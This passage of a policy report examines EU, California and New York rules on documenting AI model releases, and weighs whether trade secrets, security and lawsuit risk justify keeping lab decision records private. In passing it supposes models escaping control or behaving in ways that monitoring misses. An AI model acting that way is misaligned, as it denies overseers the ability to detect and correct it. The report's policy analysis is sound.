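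- Adopt a policy for complying with copyright law.
- Publish a summary of the content used for training.

Of these documents, only the training summary has to be public. Officials who read the others must protect any trade secrets in them.

The European Union's *Annex XI* lists what the technical documentation must contain, including the model's architecture, its licence, the compute used, and how the developer obtained and filtered the data. The developer must also describe "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". An official could then learn why BLOOM used ALiBi without searching through weeks of meeting notes. But this requirement covers the design of the model and its training, so a developer has to state the release date and the licence without explaining why it chose them.

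These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply, and the Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the EU's AI Act and took effect in late July 2026, three days after its publication (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but left the documentation duties for general-purpose models in place.

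They also gave the AI Office stronger powers over most companies that build an AI system, such as a chatbot, on their own model. Its officials can enter these companies' EU premises, copy records, question staff and order them to keep documents, whereas METR has to negotiate for that kind of access. However, these powers concern AI systems, so they may not apply to a developer that only publishes weights.

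### The exemption for open-source models

A developer doesn't have to produce either set of documentation if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The European Commission adds that the developer must not charge for the model. Developers outside the EU that meet these conditions also don't have to appoint a representative there. All exempt developers must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the training summary.

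Many open-weight models won't qualify, because the licence must let people use, modify and distribute the model. Muse Spark Open would probably fail because of its limited commercial terms.

The Commission justifies the exemption partly by arguing that open-source models are already transparent. This is reasonable for the architecture, which anyone can inspect, but not for the reasons behind it. Developers don't have to publish their training data or code to qualify, let alone any decision records. A developer can therefore release the weights under a permissive licence without having to explain its choices, either publicly or in private to a regulator. The EU could fix this by asking exempt developers for a page or two on their main design choices, which wouldn't burden small projects much.

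People who modify a model have even fewer duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, they normally count as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and then they need to document only their changes. This spares hobbyists and small companies much unnecessary paperwork. But someone who uses a short training run to strip the safeguards from an open model would usually have no duty to document the change.

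### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

The Act has stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is presumed to belong in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also add models trained with less compute if they are comparably capable. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model is not dangerous enough to belong in the group.

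The open-source exemption doesn't apply to these models. Their developers must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The technical documentation must also cover the evaluation methods, results and limitations.

Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice or by other means that the European Commission accepts. The Code's transparency chapter, reproduced in the Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), covers the two sets of documentation required for general-purpose models. Its standard form shows which answers go to the AI Office, which to national authorities and which to companies building on the model. Signatories agree to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the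 market.

The chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk, and requires much more about the release decision. Signatories give the AI Office a model report, normally by the time of release, which must:

- justify why the remaining risks are acceptable;
- identify conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- describe how the developer decided to go ahead, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

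This is close to the release record described earlier. It covers reasons, outside advice and conditions for reopening the decision, but isn't expressly required to include the alternatives or any internal dissent. The public gets a summary at most. Meta declined to sign the Code when it came out in July 2025, so it had to show compliance another way.

### California's SB 53

*California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025), in force since 1 January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", who have trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

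A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, including how it sets danger thresholds, uses outside assessors and reviews the evidence before deployment. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report covers facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results of those assessments and the role of outside evaluators. A model card can serve as the report. Publishing weights counts as deployment, but sharing a model mainly so that outsiders can evaluate it does not.

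Other records go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests. Frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control of a model that injures someone, and 24 hours to warn an appropriate authority if there is an imminent danger to life. Large developers also send summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries are the only routine reports in SB 53 that might cover a model the company has decided not to release.

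Under SB 53, a developer may remove text from a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original text for five years. Readers therefore know that something is missing, and an investigator can later check whether the stated reason was honest.

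But no official routinely checks those reasons. A company can also word its public version differently, as Anthropic did in August on the speed of its research, which leaves readers with no visible redaction to ask about. SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so selective wording would be hard to punish.

The penalties are also small. Only the attorney general can sue for them, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis of late changes to the bill. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, $1 million is 0.01%, whereas the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that failed to publish its basic report would not face this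 fine.

Staff may be a better source of enforcement. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but not to outside reviewers such as METR. An employee who gave METR the same evidence would have to rely for protection on other laws or on an agreement between METR and the company.

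### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, an amendment that replaced most of its text, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended version, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), copies SB 53's thresholds, frameworks, transparency reports and redaction rule almost word for word. It applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

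There are five main differences:

- Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, counted from when they establish that it happened or have good reason to believe it did.
- Large developers must file a statement of ownership. A private company has to list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the previous five years.
- The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations.
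- Accredited universities in New York are exempt when they do academic research on AI.
- A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme, and may consider requiring developers to report or publish more.

The last difference may be the most important, because the office could try to require a short statement of reasons for each release without a new law.

Federal opposition makes the future of both state laws less certain. President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Overturning a state law would still take an act of Congress or a successful court challenge, because an executive order can't repeal one. SB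 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. Both states can also accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule, so a national reporting system wouldn't necessarily require developers to report the same incident twice.

### Where a large open training run falls

A developer can estimate which thresholds apply before it starts training, using the rule of six operations per active parameter per token. For a run the size of Marin's 535B, with 23 billion active parameters and 18 trillion tokens, that gives:

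6 × (23 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations

| Threshold | Operations | Size of the run compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose model | 10²³ | About 25 times as large |
| EU: presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | About a quarter |
| California and New York: frontier model | 10²⁶ | About a fortieth |

Multiplying by all 535 billion parameters instead of the active ones would give 5.8 × 10²⁵ and wrongly put the model well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

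Post-training compute also counts, but it would have to be three times the pretraining compute to bring the total to 10²⁵. If the lab's next run were 25 times larger, it would use about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to trigger the EU's stricter rules but not to reach the American threshold.

An open lab of this size would therefore have few legal duties. If it made the model available in the EU under a qualifying licence, it would need a copyright policy and a public training summary. It would not have to write technical documentation unless the Commission designated the model as posing a systemic risk. Neither state law would require anything from it, including the basic transparency report, even if its revenue exceeded $500 million.

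That result is sensible if compute is a good guide to danger, but the European Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for capability. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. V3 was the base for R1, which rivalled some of the best closed models in early 2025. Under the EU's rules, a model like R1 would not face the stricter duties unless the Commission intervened.

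Developers can predict whether a compute threshold will apply, which is its advantage over tests of dangerous capabilities. Those tests would be more relevant, but a lab has to train the model before it can run them. Outsiders can also check the compute calculation if the developer publishes the numbers of active parameters and tokens, as openly developed projects do. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the state's definitions, taking into account how easily developers can predict their status and outsiders can verify it.

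### Reasons, rejected options and dissent

These laws mostly require developers to disclose procedures and conclusions. California requires developers to give reasons for changing a framework or redacting a document, but not for releasing a model. A large developer could publish a good framework, summarise its test results accurately and deploy the model without explaining why those results were good enough. New York's amended law doesn't require reasons for a release either.

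The EU's technical documentation rules require developers to explain their design choices but not the release. The Code requires signatories to explain the release in a model report, but only for the most capable models. Neither the three laws nor the Code expressly requires a developer to record the options it rejected or the objections its staff raised. A lawsuit might reveal some of this information if someone recorded it.

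When Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026, for example, SB 53 might have required the company to summarise its risk assessments, but not to explain why it was keeping the weights private.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual independent audits from 2030 to assess whether developers were following their own safety protocols, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The final law has no such requirement. Developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but nobody has to verify that the decision to deploy a model followed the published framework.

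### Early evidence of compliance

It is too early to say how well developers comply. In the EU, most of the documents are confidential, and for the first year the Commission treated signatories that had not fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith. California's first annual summaries of incident and whistleblower reports are due from 1 January 2027, and New York's first report is due a year later.

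Companies have started producing the required documents. Anthropic published a framework for SB 53 in December 2025, separately from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. This separation affects enforcement because SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its statutory framework, not for missing a goal on a voluntary roadmap.

An early dispute over OpenAI's compliance depended on how the company's framework was worded. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework required them only for models with a further capability, which this one lacked. California requires a company to follow the framework it writes, so a vague framework is safer for the company than a precise one.

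Meta released Muse Spark Open in October and promised a full evaluation report "soon". If the model was new or substantially modified and its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, SB 53 required summaries of the risk assessments by the day of release. The promise doesn't show that Meta broke the law, because a short summary can meet this requirement before a fuller report is ready. A developer may therefore have to provide little detail before people can download the weights.

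### A safe harbour for open-weight developers

Some proposals offer developers legal protection in return for openness. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes a safe harbour from antitrust law for companies that commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models have passed independent risk evaluations. Antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors, and leading AI companies want this protection so that they can work together against security threats, including the theft and copying of their models.

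This would make part of a roadmap a condition of legal protection, and help developers who can't plan around American releases because those releases are voluntary and irregular. But a company that preferred to keep its best technology private might blame a late release on the risk evaluation. The bargain would work better if the company had to publish the evaluator's verdict, the threshold and the reason for any delay. Protection from antitrust law would also be less risky to offer than protection from lawsuits by people harmed by a model, which could weaken a developer's reasons to test carefully.

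### The three laws compared

| | EU: general-purpose models | EU: systemic risk | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status in December 2026** | In force, with fines since August | In force, with fines since August | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| **Developers covered** | Those putting a model on the EU market; open-source models largely exempt from documentation | Those with models above 10²⁵ operations or designated by the Commission | Those above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Same thresholds, with a link to New York |
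| **Main documents** | Technical documentation, information for companies building on the model, training summary | The same, plus evaluations and risk assessments; a model report under the Code | Framework, transparency report, internal-use risk summaries, incident reports | The same, plus a statement of ownership |
| **Reasons required** | For key design choices | Also for going ahead, under the Code | For framework changes and redactions | For framework changes and redactions |
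| **Rejected options or dissent** | Not expressly | Not expressly | No | No |
| **Deadlines** | Ready when the model goes on the market, then kept current | Notice within two weeks; model report normally by release | Transparency report by deployment; incidents within 15 days | Transparency report by deployment; incidents within 72 hours |
| **Readers** | Regulators on request and companies building on the model; the public sees the training summary | Mainly the AI Office | The public; the Office of Emergency Services for confidential reports | The public; a state office for confidential reports |
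| **Retention** | Ten years under the Code | Ten years under the Code | Five years for redacted text | Five years for redacted text |
| **Maximum penalty** | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations, for large developers |

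## Do trade secrets and security justify keeping decision records private?

California and New York let developers remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they have to publish. Labs would want the same exceptions for decision records, and could stretch them to cover almost everything. Their four main arguments are that rivals would copy their training recipes, plans would reveal their strategy, safety findings would help attackers, and details of their systems would help thieves.

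### The arguments for secrecy

The most detailed argument about rivals comes from xAI's lawsuit against another California law, AB 2013. Since January 2026 that law has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, how much there is and how the developer cleaned it. xAI asked a federal court to suspend the law, and xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) gives its reasons:

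- A model is only as good as its data, and companies compete by finding sources that others have missed. Many developers might train a legal model on text from courts' websites, but only some would think of less obvious sources. A rival that learned of such a source would immediately go and get it.
- The size of a dataset helps rivals work out what they lack.
- Cleaning methods show which data the company thinks is most useful.
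- Consumers care about how well a model performs, so the only readers likely to benefit are competitors.

A decision log would reveal more than the summary xAI objected to, because it would include what the company tried and rejected. xAI also gives its own engineers access only to the datasets they need, and only for as long as they need them. A detailed public log could expose information that the company keeps from some of its staff.

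A similar argument applies to strategy, because rivals who read that a lab has decided to train a larger model or drop a product can prepare for it. Anthropic gave a related reason for redacting METR's November assessment, saying it removed information that could speed up other developers. A lab that fears a race can also argue that speeding up its rivals would leave everyone less time for safety work.

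The security argument for keeping records private is that some could help attackers, whether or not they would help competitors. A record of a safety decision might include a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards, or describe behaviour that the lab's monitoring misses. A thief might learn from a record of how a lab stores its weights which defences the lab considered and rejected.

### Which parts of a record are sensitive?

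These arguments apply to some fields of a decision record much more than others:

| Field | Value to a rival | Value to an attacker or thief | What a developer could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | High before launch, low afterwards | Usually none | The decision, once the developer has acted on it |
| Date | Low | Low, unless it shows how long a flaw has gone unfixed | The date |
| Decider | Someone to recruit | Someone to harass or deceive | A job title, and a name for senior staff |
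| Options rejected | **High** for training methods, low for ways of releasing a model | Usually low | Release options at once, training methods later |
| Evidence | **High** for training results | **High** for working attacks and gaps in monitoring | Findings, without the methods |
| Reasons | Moderate if they reveal future plans | Usually low | Most of them |
| Dissent | Low | Low, unless the objection describes a flaw | Whether anyone objected, and about what |
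| Conditions for reopening | Low | Moderate if they show how to avoid detection | All except monitoring triggers |
| Links to results | Same as for evidence | Same as for evidence | Same as for evidence |

A hyperparameter is a setting the team chooses before training, such as the learning rate. Knowing which values failed could spare a rival many expensive experiments, but it would not help an attacker.

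A working way to get past a model's safeguards is far more useful to attackers than to rivals. If the model is closed, the developer can fix the weakness and then publish the details. That doesn't work for open weights, because the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. It can still disclose that it found a weakness, how serious it was and who accepted the risk.

The name of the person who made a decision reveals no technical information, but publishing it could expose them to harassment, attempts to trick them into giving access, or job offers from competitors. Publishing their job title instead avoids most of these problems and still shows who had the authority.

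Rivals do not learn how to train a model, or attackers how to misuse one, from reading that two of seven reviewers opposed a release because of biological risks. The more serious objection to publishing dissent is that staff might stop expressing it, but that concern is unrelated to trade secrets or security.

Developers' existing records don't follow this pattern. The model cards for gpt-oss and Inkling both leave out who made the decision and any dissent, yet OpenAI published detailed test results, which belong to the most sensitive field. Trade secrets and security don't explain these omissions well, though both companies may have had other reasons for them.

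### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores AI companies on how much they disclose. It assesses each company's flagship model on 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 cover the data, computing power and other resources used to build the model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and what the company does to prevent harm.

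Seven of the 13 companies in this edition prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Two researchers separately scored every indicator, agreed on 89.4% of them, and discussed the rest. The companies then had a chance to respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average. A company can therefore score low because it has something to hide or because it put little effort into replying.

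In this latest edition, published in December 2025, the average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored highest with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each. The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. The fall since then exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour, because 55 of the indicators are new, only nine are unchanged, and the researchers made several of the others stricter.

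Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's transparency score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, though part of each drop probably comes from the new indicators. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. One company that declined said this kind of transparency was inappropriate for firms that sell to businesses, but the three highest-scoring companies all sell to businesses.

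If companies mainly wanted to protect trade secrets, they would disclose least about the subjects most useful to rivals. The scores fit that explanation only partly:

| Subject | Average score | Would disclosure help a rival? |
|---|---|---|
| Size, languages and content of the training data | 15% | Yes |
| How many people use the model, and for what | 25% | Somewhat, by showing where the customers are |
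| Computing power, energy and water | 26% | Yes, by showing the scale of training |
| How the company acquired its data | 31% | Yes |
| Risks | 32% | Usually little |
| Release, including stages, thresholds and changes | 69% | Usually little |

None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure the model's abilities. A rival would gain almost nothing from that figure. But a large overlap would make the company's test scores look less impressive, so embarrassment is at least as plausible a reason for withholding it as competition. Some companies may also not have measured the overlap, since doing so takes work.

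Developers of open-weight models averaged 50, compared with 35 for developers of closed models. The difference comes from IBM and AI21 Labs. The other three open-weight developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged about 30, below the closed developers' average. Publishing weights is therefore a poor sign of how open a company will be about anything else.

### What the index shows about governance and security

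Several of the index's indicators concern governance. Nine of the companies had disclosed a roadmap, seven had disclosed the stages of their model's release, and seven had disclosed the level of risk they would consider unacceptable. Only three had published a chart showing how the teams behind the model were organised. Other indicators cover whistleblower protection and bodies that review a model before deployment.

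The index doesn't cover who approved a particular release, what alternatives they rejected or whether anyone objected. A company can get the roadmap point by describing upcoming products, without setting dates or later reporting whether it met them. The index also leaves out non-profit and academic developers, so Ai2 and Marin have no scores. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers, but it doesn't show that outsiders could reconstruct any of IBM's decisions.

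The index provides some evidence against the broadest version of the security argument. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their weights from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues believe companies can disclose this much with little or no loss of security. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration certain security practices had published nothing about them by the end of 2024. Some companies disclosed their practices only after the index's researchers asked, which suggests that nobody had pressed them before.

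This evidence covers only general descriptions of security measures, so it doesn't show that a lab could safely publish a map of its network or a list of unfixed weaknesses. A developer that plans to publish its weights has less to fear from their theft, but it still has to protect them until release. It also has to protect its users' data and any models it keeps private.

### Do companies lose out by publishing their methods?

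A rival might want to read a developer's decision log to avoid repeating its experiments. IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, made up of $4 million for processing data, $2 million for testing hyperparameters, $2 million for the final pretraining run and $2 million for post-training. A competitor building a similar model could spend less on finding good settings if it knew what IBM had tried.

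IBM published its costs and data sources anyway, but it also sells many other products, and its business customers may value knowing what went into a model. Writer is a better test because it is a start-up that depends on its models and keeps their weights private. It scored 72, including full marks for disclosing its computing power. Neither company is among the leaders in AI, so their experience may not apply to a lab whose main advantage is a better training method.

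DeepSeek is closer to that position. Its technical reports on V3 and R1 describe the models' design and training in detail, including how it used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to teach R1 to reason. In the index, DeepSeek and Alibaba each earned three-quarters of the points for describing the model, while OpenAI and Google earned none. But the two Chinese labs earned only 17% of the points for explaining how they acquired their data, the ingredient that xAI considers most valuable.

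A company can also gain from letting others use its work. Linåker and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg as saying that Llama would improve as more people used it, and mention a leaked memo in which Google developers warned that Google had "no moat" against open source. Meta later kept Muse Spark private for six months, so a company can decide differently when it is trying to catch up.

These cases show that publishing detailed methods needn't ruin a developer, but they don't rule out smaller losses, because nobody knows how DeepSeek or IBM would have done if they had kept more secret. Companies that expect to lose most from publishing are also least likely to do it, so their losses wouldn't appear in the evidence. DeepSeek belongs to a hedge fund, which may make it less concerned about losing sales.

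### Copying without access to records

Rivals can also copy a model by distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. Keeping decision records private would do little to prevent distillation, because a rival needs only to send the model questions and save the answers.

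The dispute supports the labs' claim that rivals want to copy them, but not any particular estimate of the harm. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. A rival's benefit from reading a decision log would be at least as hard to measure.

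Secrecy about training data can also protect companies accused of copying. A record of data sources would show whether a developer had trained on another company's model. Only seven of the 13 companies in the index disclosed which models their own were derived from. An American lab that wants to know who has distilled its models would benefit if its rivals published the kind of information xAI wants to keep private.

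Knowledge also spreads when people change jobs. xAI accused OpenAI of hiring away its staff and encouraging them to steal confidential information. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), a judge dismissed the case in June for the second time because asking a new employee about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. Former employees still have to keep trade secrets, but they remember which approaches looked promising and which failed. Rivals may therefore learn less from a published log than developers fear.

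### What xAI had to prove

Under California law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has tried to keep secret. xAI's confidentiality agreements and access controls were good evidence that it had tried. But in March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to suspend AB 2013 while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that xAI had not claimed to use unique datasets, datasets of unusual size, or distinctive cleaning methods. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

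The judge accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, so the ruling shows only that xAI had argued too generally. He thought the claim that consumers couldn't use the information strained credulity. xAI's best argument was that the law violated its freedom of speech by forcing it to publish, and the judge saw a "distinct possibility" that it would win on this point.

An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by the 28th. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The Knight Institute argues in a brief, described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), that the public needs disclosure laws because large technology companies control what outsiders learn about their systems. A broad free speech win for xAI could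 threaten any law that required developers to publish decision records, even if the records contained no secrets.

OpenAI and Anthropic posted their training data summaries without suing. In *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) notes that if California accepts those summaries, xAI will find it harder to argue that complying means giving away secrets. Sokhansanj also thinks xAI's property claim may be stronger because AB 2013 covers models released as far back as 2022, before the law existed. A law on decision records could avoid that problem by applying only to decisions made after it took effect.

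### Publishing later

A developer can protect technical information by delaying publication until the information has lost much of its commercial value. The short gap between the best closed and open-weight models suggests that a lead in capability often lasts months rather than years, although the developer that catches up may have used a different method. xAI released the weights of Grok 2 about a year after launching it. A similar delay might suit a record of rejected training methods. The developer could seal the record in the meantime to show later that it had not changed the text.

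Some secrets last longer. For example, xAI could reasonably say that it still uses Grok 2's data sources to train newer models. A developer could ask for a longer delay for data sources, but it should set an end date in advance. Otherwise, it could keep extending the delay for as long as the record was embarrassing.

Delayed publication is much less suitable for the reasons behind a release. If outsiders learn a year later that a lab ignored a serious objection, people will already have downloaded the weights. On the day of release, the lab should publish its reasons, the role of whoever made the decision, and whether anyone dissented, even if some of the evidence has to wait.

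### Publishing a summary

A summary lets a company disclose something without revealing its methods, but even an accurate summary can contain little information. Popular AI reports that OpenAI's summary under AB 2013 covers data across its systems and divides it into broad groups, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and synthetic data. xAI's is similarly general. An illustrator couldn't use either summary to find out whether a company had trained on a particular drawing.

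A summary of a decision could be too vague to be useful. "We considered several options and chose the safest" could describe almost any release. A useful summary would at least list the options, identify the main disagreement and explain what settled it. For example, a lab could disclose that it had considered giving security firms a month of early access but chose two weeks because the firms had stopped finding serious flaws, and an attacker would learn very little from this.

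### Redacting a record with reasons

Redaction preserves more of the original than a summary does, and readers can see where something is missing. Wan and colleagues give credit for explaining a gap in their scoring. If a contract prevents a company from disclosing something, the company can usually still earn the point by being clear about its obligation.

A company can abuse a security exception by describing almost anything embarrassing as a security risk. Suppose a lab's record showed that its model had failed a safety test and that managers had then dropped the test. The lab could redact the whole passage on the grounds that it describes how the test works, and outsiders would not learn about the managers' decision, which is more important than the test's details.

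A lab should therefore redact individual details instead of whole fields. In this example, it could remove the test's questions but leave in the failure and the decision to drop the test. It should also have to be as specific as Judge Bernal wanted xAI to be, explaining to an independent reviewer how each redacted detail could be misused and by whom. Calling a detail "commercially sensitive" would not be enough. The reviewer could then publish how many redactions it had read and how many it considered unjustified, without revealing their contents.

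### Giving different readers different access

*AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) argues that companies should decide what to disclose by asking who needs the information and what decision it would inform. Wallace works for the Partnership on AI and Allison-Hope is a consultant to it. The Partnership published the disclosure recommendations they discuss. Their main example is Anthropic's threat report of September 2026, which is meant to help governments, security teams and other developers. It describes specific cases of misuse, including a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Anthropic had already disrupted the activity described in the report, so publishing these cases was safer than publishing a weakness that attackers could still exploit.

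The public version of a decision record could give the decision, the decider's role, the main reasons and whether anyone dissented. Researchers or business customers could read more under a confidentiality agreement, and a reviewer or regulator could read the full record. Courts already allow restricted access to AI training data. xAI's motion cites a protective order in a case against OpenAI as evidence that such data is valuable. But courts normally issue these orders to let the other side examine confidential material under strict conditions, so the order is also evidence that outsiders can scrutinize material that stays secret.

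Restricted access has its own risks. Every additional reader could leak something, a competitor might get in by funding a researcher, and a regulator's archive of unfixed flaws would attract hackers. A lab that chooses who gets access can exclude its critics. Among the companies in the index, only Amazon and IBM published how many outsiders had special access to their models, so the public usually can't tell how many people could check a company's claims. A lab that offers restricted access to its records should at least publish its admission rules, how many people it has admitted and refused, and its reasons for each refusal.

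## Do written records expose labs to lawsuits and make staff less candid?

A lab can decide who reads its confidential records until somebody sues it. During discovery in an American lawsuit, each side can make the other hand over relevant documents, including emails and chat messages, and can question witnesses under oath. A judge can refuse requests that would cost too much for what is at stake, and can keep trade secrets out of public view, but a company can't withhold a document just because it is embarrassing.

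The main exception is attorney-client privilege, which protects messages that a client and a lawyer exchange in confidence to seek or give legal advice. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, and copying a lawyer into a discussion among engineers doesn't make it privileged. Most of a decision record would therefore be open to discovery, including the rejected options, the test results and any dissent.

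Suppose a safety researcher writes before a release, "This model could help someone write ransomware, and our tests are too weak to rule it out." The lab tests for two more weeks and then publishes the weights. A criminal later uses the model to attack a hospital, which sues the lab. The hospital has to show that the lab was careless, and the note is good evidence that the lab knew about the danger. The hospital's lawyer can question the researcher under oath and read that sentence to the jury without mentioning the extra tests. Colleagues who see this may keep their own doubts to themselves.

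### What internal records did in three copyright cases

Copyright lawsuits provide the best evidence of what happens to AI companies' internal records in court. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, 13 authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Court filings that became public in January 2025 quoted staff discussing LibGen, a website that offers pirated books. One engineer wrote that downloading such files on a company laptop "doesn't feel right". According to another document, the team had approval to use LibGen after the question was escalated to "MZ", apparently Mark Zuckerberg. The Authors Guild, which campaigns for writers, quotes an employee who thought the best training resources were "definitely books".

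Meta still won the first stage in June 2025, when Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the training was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. According to Publishers Weekly's *Meta wins AI copyright case but judge writes roadmap for authors revenge*, he found that the authors had not adequately shown how Meta's actions harmed them. Messages about what Meta's staff knew could not prove that harm. Chhabria also stressed that he was not declaring Meta's conduct lawful.

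The rest of the case concerns how Meta got the books. The authors say that Meta uploaded pirated copies to other people while downloading its own, and records of how engineers set up the downloads could matter a great deal here. In 2026 Chhabria let the authors add a claim that Meta had contributed to other people's infringement (Daily Journal's *Judge allows Meta to amend copyright claim*). On the same day, according to MLex, the Supreme Court made such claims harder to win. The authors' next brief is due on 11 December (AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc*), and the hearing is on 25 February 2027 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey v. Meta gets scheduling order* (2026)). Chhabria decided in July that the authors must wait to appeal the fair use ruling (Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026)).

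Anthropic, like Meta, had downloaded pirated books, but it did worse in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that it could train on books it had bought, but not keep a permanent library of pirated ones. Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta’s Training of AI Models* (2025) explains that Alsup assessed the training and the pirated library separately, while Chhabria treated Meta's downloads as part of the training. The results therefore differed more because of the judges' legal reasoning than because of what either company's staff had written.

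Alsup quoted internal records, including chief executive Dario Amodei's wish to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog" in obtaining books, and evidence that Anthropic had become less keen, for legal reasons, to train on pirated copies but kept them anyway. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* (Pawlak, 2026) reports that a judge approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 and overruled all 53 objections. Several appeals followed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

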